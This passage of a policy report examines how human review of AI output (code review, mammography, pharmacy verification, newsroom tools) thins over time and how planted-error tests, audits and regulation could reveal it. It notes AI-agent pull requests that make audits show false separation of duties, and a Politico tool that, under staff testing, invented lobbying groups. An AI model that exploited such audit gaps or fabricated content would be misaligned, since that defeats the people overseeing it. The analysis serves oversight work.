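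| Re-read merged changes blind, as first submitted | 100 a quarter, at random | 33 hours a quarter | A clear rise in escaped bugs over several quarters |
| Compare the re-readers' findings with the original reviewers' | Yearly, on about 400 changes | A few hours | Many bugs found by only one of the two |
| Audit changes to the reporting tool | 352, all from one AI version | 117 hours, once | Any bug: keep human review |
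| Test reviewers with the AI off | 100 buggy and 100 clean changes, shared among the team, twice a year | 33 hours each time | Catch rate below the team's chosen minimum |
| Chart escaped bugs by merge date | Monthly | Little | A month above the upper limit |

These times assume 20 minutes to plant a bug or to re-read or audit a change, and 10 minutes for an ordinary review. The larger regular tests take about 81 hours a quarter, or 1.4% of the team's working time. The 352 audits would take most of one quarter because the team submits only about 31 changes to the reporting tool each week.

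If all 352 are clean, the team can stop human review of those changes but still include them in the blind re-reading. When the supplier replaces the AI model, the team resumes human review until 352 audits of the new version's changes have also come back clean. If reviewers catch fewer planted bugs while coverage stays at 100%, the team should first reduce the number of changes each person reviews. Requiring a second approval would add to the same reviewers' workload and could make their reviews even less thorough.

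## What regulators and auditors can see

An organization can test its checks by planting errors in its own work, but a regulator mostly has to rely on the records that rules require organizations to keep. Many of those rules require a check but not evidence that it still finds errors.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, but they don't apply yet. They will cover a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and remote biometric identification, from 2 December 2027. AI in regulated products, which includes most software that reads mammograms, will be covered from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. Newsroom tools and AI code reviewers are generally in neither group.

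Lawmakers postponed the dates partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had come out by then. In May, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) still described guidance on the high-risk requirements as future work. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the drafts do make clear that involving a person does not take a system out of the high-risk category.

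Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, companies that build a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. For most uses, the article does not require a person to check each output. A screening programme could probably comply without having a person read low-risk mammograms, as long as competent staff monitored the system and could intervene.

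Remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But the rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A wrong match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a refused entry.

This rule amounts to double reading, and under the European Commission's *Article 12*, the system's logs must identify the people who verified the results. An inspector could therefore find a match that only one person verified, but it would be harder to detect a second verifier who simply agreed with the first. The Act's explanatory text, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two to be the person operating the system. "Separately" suggests two distinct judgments, but the article doesn't explicitly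 require hiding the first answer from the second person, and the minimum log doesn't include how long either person looked at the match.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organizations that use high-risk systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to report serious incidents. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system at work. Deployers otherwise have considerable freedom in how they organize oversight.

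Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. In breast screening, six months would be far too short, because a missed cancer may take two or three years to appear. An investigator would then need the log to see what the AI marked and how the radiologist responded.

Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how overseers stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone would verify their competence for a period when the AI is unavailable. The July 2026 amendments did not fill this gap. They left Articles 12, 14 and 26 unchanged but softened a general duty on AI training, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Organizations must now support their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

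Deployers will also have to decide what counts as evidence of oversight. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that an organizational chart is not enough. It recommends that deployers be able to name the reviewer and document that person's authority, the events that trigger intervention, and what happens when the system behaves abnormally. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission forum, suggests a harder test, which is whether a hospital could show what a clinician had seen when overriding a confident AI recommendation six months earlier. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that people write a justification for high-stakes decisions in their own words. These records would give an auditor far more to examine than a signature, but they still wouldn't show what share of the AI's errors people catch.

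Mammography software may no longer have to meet the high-risk requirements. Under a December 2025 Commission proposal, medical devices would stay within the Act's scope but be exempt from those requirements, although the Commission could add rules later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the proposal. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organizations, warns of new risks to patients. Its members have a commercial interest in more testing, but the concern is reasonable because Article 14 would otherwise have applied to the kind of software that is replacing radiologists' readings.

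### Breast screening registers

Germany's screening rules require two doctors to read each mammogram independently, so a German programme can use AI to shorten a reading but not to drop one. In France, a second radiologist reads the mammograms that the first considered normal. Norway and the United Kingdom also use two readers as standard. European guidelines recommend double reading too but leave more room for local decisions, and the Stockholm hospital and the Danish capital region have both brought AI into routine reading. The British government chose to test the change first, and in 2025 it announced EDITH, a trial of AI involving nearly 700,000 women.

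Where the rules require two readers, the usual evidence of a second reading is a recorded result, which doesn't show whether the second reader looked carefully. More detailed records can provide a clue. Norway's breast screening records include each radiologist's separate score for each breast, so a researcher can count the cancers that only the second reader flagged. If that number fell towards zero, the second reading might have become a formality, or AI might have helped the first reader find more cancers. To help tell which, the researcher would also need to look at interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings.

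American federal law does not require a second reader for mammograms, but it does require clinics to calculate their detection rate, their recall rate and the share of positive results that turn out to be cancer. Clinics can calculate all three without knowing how many cancers they missed. A clinic that screens 10,000 women a year might find 50 cancers. If its radiologists began to defer to software and missed a tenth of those, the count would fall to 45. That drop would be hard to distinguish from chance, which can move the count by about 14 in either direction.

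British readers also take a test called PERFORMS, in which they read difficult mammograms with known answers. This comes much closer to measuring how well they check mammograms. But readers know they are being tested. Some readers also missed more cancers when the software's marks were on screen, so a score from unaided reading may not apply to work with AI.

### Pharmacy permits, waivers and inspections

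In the United States, state boards of pharmacy issue permits to pharmacies, license pharmacists and inspect the premises. Their association, NABP, reports that pharmacies already use AI in prescription verification and lists overreliance on AI among the risks. NABP emphasizes pharmacist oversight as a protection.

The usual record of a pharmacist's oversight is a name or initials. An inspector can find a prescription that nobody signed, but one patient received 30 mg oxycodone tablets instead of 5 mg ones even though a pharmacist had done the final verification. The records would look the same whether a pharmacist carefully checked the orders that software had cleared or only glanced at them.

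A waiver usually leaves a better record than a permit, because the state has to write down which rule it is suspending and on what terms. Utah's agreements on AI prescriptions, for example, set out how much physicians must review at each stage, so an outsider can see which check is shrinking and when.

Inspectors can also watch people work. Observers in the pharmacies measured a gap in patient counseling between Boston and Phoenix that a review of written policies would not have revealed.

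In 2016, *Chicago Tribune* reporters tested whether pharmacists catch dangerous orders by taking prescriptions for pairs of drugs that are hazardous together to 255 pharmacies. At 52% of them, staff sold both drugs without mentioning the danger. If the pharmacies were typical, that estimate is accurate to within about six percentage points. The failures had nothing to do with AI, but a pharmacy board could use the same test to find out whether warnings become rarer or more common after pharmacies adopt it.

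### Software changes in financial and security audits

No general law requires programmers to review each other's code, but many companies face audits that cover changes to software. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires American public companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. Because software produces the accounts, auditors typically take a sample of changes and look for evidence of testing, approval, and separation of duties, which means that nobody can both write and release a change alone. Many software suppliers also commission a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor examines their security controls on behalf of customers. The SOC 2 criteria require a company to test and approve changes, but do not require a colleague to read the code.

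Whether an AI reviewer satisfies a SOC 2 audit depends largely on how the company describes its controls. If its policy requires a second engineer's approval, an AI approval is a violation that the auditor should report. But the company can rewrite the policy to require only an AI review and automated tests for low-risk changes. Those changes would then no longer violate the policy, though an auditor might question whether the new control is adequate. Customers might notice the new wording if they compared the company's SOC 2 reports from successive years.

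PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires a review of custom code before release and lets automated tools do it. If a company chooses manual review, the reviewer must be someone other than the author. Rules under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act require financial firms to keep the people who approve changes independent of those who request or make them. Authors who approve their own work would generally fail both requirements.

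AI agents make it harder to tell who the author of a code change is. GitHub does not let people approve their own pull requests, but an agent may open a pull request from its own account, and the person who gave it the task may then approve it. Unless the platform or the company counts that person as the author, an auditor will see two names and an apparent separation of duties, although no colleague has looked at the change. The choice of whether to count that person as the author also reversed a finding in the study by Agarwal and colleagues.

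Sampling works well for finding missing approvals. At the company that He and colleagues studied, 32% of pull requests had no human review by April 2026. If the policy had required one, an auditor who picked 25 changes at random would have had less than one chance in 10,000 of finding only reviewed ones. But an auditor who looked only for approvals would not have detected thinning, because about 70% of the changes that people reviewed had a silent approval, and all of those would have passed.

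With little extra work, auditors could use the same logs to compare the length of a change with the time between its last revision and its approval. That time is the longest the reviewer could have spent reading the final version before approving it. Auditors would have reason to ask about a 2,000-line change approved within 40 seconds of its last revision, although the reviewer might have read an earlier version.

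### Newsrooms and the Politico arbitration

No American regulator inspects how newspapers check their stories. The EU has one relevant rule, a provision of the AI Act in force since August 2026. Publishers must disclose that AI generated a text on a matter of public interest, unless the text has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. This exemption gives publishers a reason to keep a human reviewer, but also a reason to count a quick look as a review, because the Act doesn't define how thorough the review must be.

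In unionized newsrooms, a labor contract can provide more information. The contract at Politico, an American political news company, required 60 days' notice before management introduced AI that would materially affect journalists' duties. It also required any use of AI in newsgathering to meet the company's ethical standards and involve human oversight.

The union challenged two Politico products. In 2024, Politico published live AI-generated summaries of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. In 2025, it gave paying subscribers a tool that wrote policy reports from its journalism. Staff who tested the tool got it to describe the lobbying work of invented groups, including a guild of basket weavers. Management argued that the newsroom's editorial rules did not apply to the report tool because it came from outside the newsroom.

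In November 2025, the arbitrator ruled for the union on both products, finding that Politico had broken the contract by failing to give notice and by publishing AI output without the required human oversight. The arbitrator accepted that AI was faster, but found that it could not yet match people's accuracy and judgment when used this way.

The ruling came about 15 months after the first summaries appeared, so enforcing the contract was a slow way to restore a check. The contract also binds only Politico, though other unions can bargain for similar terms, as McClatchy's journalists have tried to do. The case was comparatively easy to prove because readers could see the products and no editor had reviewed the output in advance. If an editor had skimmed and approved each summary, the union would have had to argue about how much reading counts as oversight, probably without a record of how long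 the editor spent.

### Practice requirements in nuclear power and aviation

Nuclear and aviation regulators require people to keep practicing, which is rare in the other rules described here. American reactor operators must work a minimum number of shifts, equal to 56 to 60 hours per quarter, or about 11% of a full-time job. According to Gan and Gan, operators must also practice certain abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary. An inspector can compare the claimed shifts with staffing records, and the annual operating test shows whether the practice is working.

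The aviation rule measures manual flying skill less directly. An American airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. A pilot can meet that requirement while the autopilot flies nearly all of each trip. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often, citing an increase in handling errors. Three years later, the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots who use automation stay proficient in manual flight. The FAA also could not easily determine how often pilots flew manually.

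In a study of 126 airline pilots that Gan and Gan cite, recent practice predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flight experience did. The study was observational, so it can't prove that practice caused the difference, but it suggests that years of service would be a poor substitute when records of recent manual flying are missing.

Breast screening already has minimums of this kind. British readers must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, and American radiologists 960 every two years. AI will make these minimums harder to meet. A programme that screens 100,000 women a year with double reading produces 200,000 readings, enough for 40 people to reach 5,000 each. If readings fell by 44%, as in the MASAI trial, there would be enough for 22 people, and under the Córdoba procedure only 14. The minimum would keep those 14 practised, but the programme would have far fewer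 readers available if it had to switch the AI off. The requirement would also need to specify how many readings must be done without AI.

Counting only reviewers can also make capacity look sufficient when there is a shortage at a later step. Between 2024 and 2025, submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rose by 59.8%, and the number of reviewers more than doubled. But area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help make the decisions, increased by only 31.9%, so the number of papers per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1.

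### Three ways to make lost checks visible

Regulators could require organizations to report when they remove a check, to report incidents, or to test how many errors their checks catch.

| Requirement | What it reveals | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report removed checks | Checks that managers chose to abolish, replace or limit, and the date | Thinned checks, and those that are no longer independent | A short report for each change, plus any waiting period |
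| Report incidents | Errors that did harm and that someone noticed | Errors that nobody noticed or traced to the check | Investigations, and staff who fear blame |
| Test catch rates | Whether a check still finds errors, however it has changed | Kinds of error that the tests leave out | Dozens of tests per site, and safeguards to protect the public |

Reports of removed checks are the least expensive option. They would also give researchers the date of each change, which is needed to compare error rates before and after it. Organizations that kept the check could serve as a comparison group. However, the reports would miss checks that become less thorough, because nobody decides to make that change. Managers might also avoid reporting a removal by keeping a nominal sign-off.

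Incident reports are better evidence that people are getting hurt, but they are a poor early warning. Suppose 40 errors a year get past a hospital's checks and one in 20 leads to a report, which averages two reports a year. If the checks weaken and 120 errors get through, the average rises to six. The hospital would have about a 55% chance of filing six or more reports in a given year. Among 100 hospitals whose checks had not changed, one or two would file that many by chance. A hospital that encourages honest reporting may also look worse than one that discourages it.

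Of the three, only tests of catch rates would directly detect thinning, but they are expensive to run at every site. Detecting a fall from 90% to 70% takes 62 seeded errors at each site per period, so a board would need 31,000 tests each period to monitor 500 pharmacies individually. Sampling across the whole state, as the *Tribune* did in and around Chicago, takes only a few hundred visits. That would show whether the average pharmacy is getting worse, but not which ones are.

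A regulator with little money would probably do best to require all organizations to report removed checks and reserve the tests for work where a missed error can kill or seriously injure someone. Organizations could run the tests themselves, as long as outsiders chose the errors and repeated some of the tests. Incident reports would still help find kinds of error that nobody thought to test for.

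### The case against requiring human checks

A legal requirement for a human check can preserve the check only as a formality. The policy at the Australian children's hospital took up nurses' time with double checks that were almost never independent. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect. He added that requiring oversight can do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. The person who signs may also take the blame for an error they had no realistic chance of catching.

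Such a rule can also delay better care, and it lets more errors through if it requires an overworked second person in place of a machine that catches more of them. A law requiring two radiologists would have left the Stockholm hospital with its backlog, and there is little sign that the second radiologist would have found more cancers than the AI.

Regulators could avoid this by setting a standard for results and letting organizations choose how to meet it. For example, a breast screening programme would have to keep interval cancers below a certain rate, whether people or software read the images. This approach suits errors that are common and surface quickly. It works less well for breast screening, because interval cancers are rare and slow to appear. It works even worse for errors so rare that one organization might see a single case in a decade. A bad replacement for a human check could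 harm many people before anyone could detect the problem in the results.

For those cases, it makes sense to keep the human check as the default but let organizations earn an exemption. They would have to measure what the check catches, show that its replacement catches at least as much, and restore the check if later tests go badly. Utah's conditions for reducing physicians' reviews are an early version of this, but they rely more on agreement between physicians and AI than on tests with known errors. The human check should meet the same standard, so a regulator has little reason to keep requiring a second signature if the hospital can't show that it finds errors.
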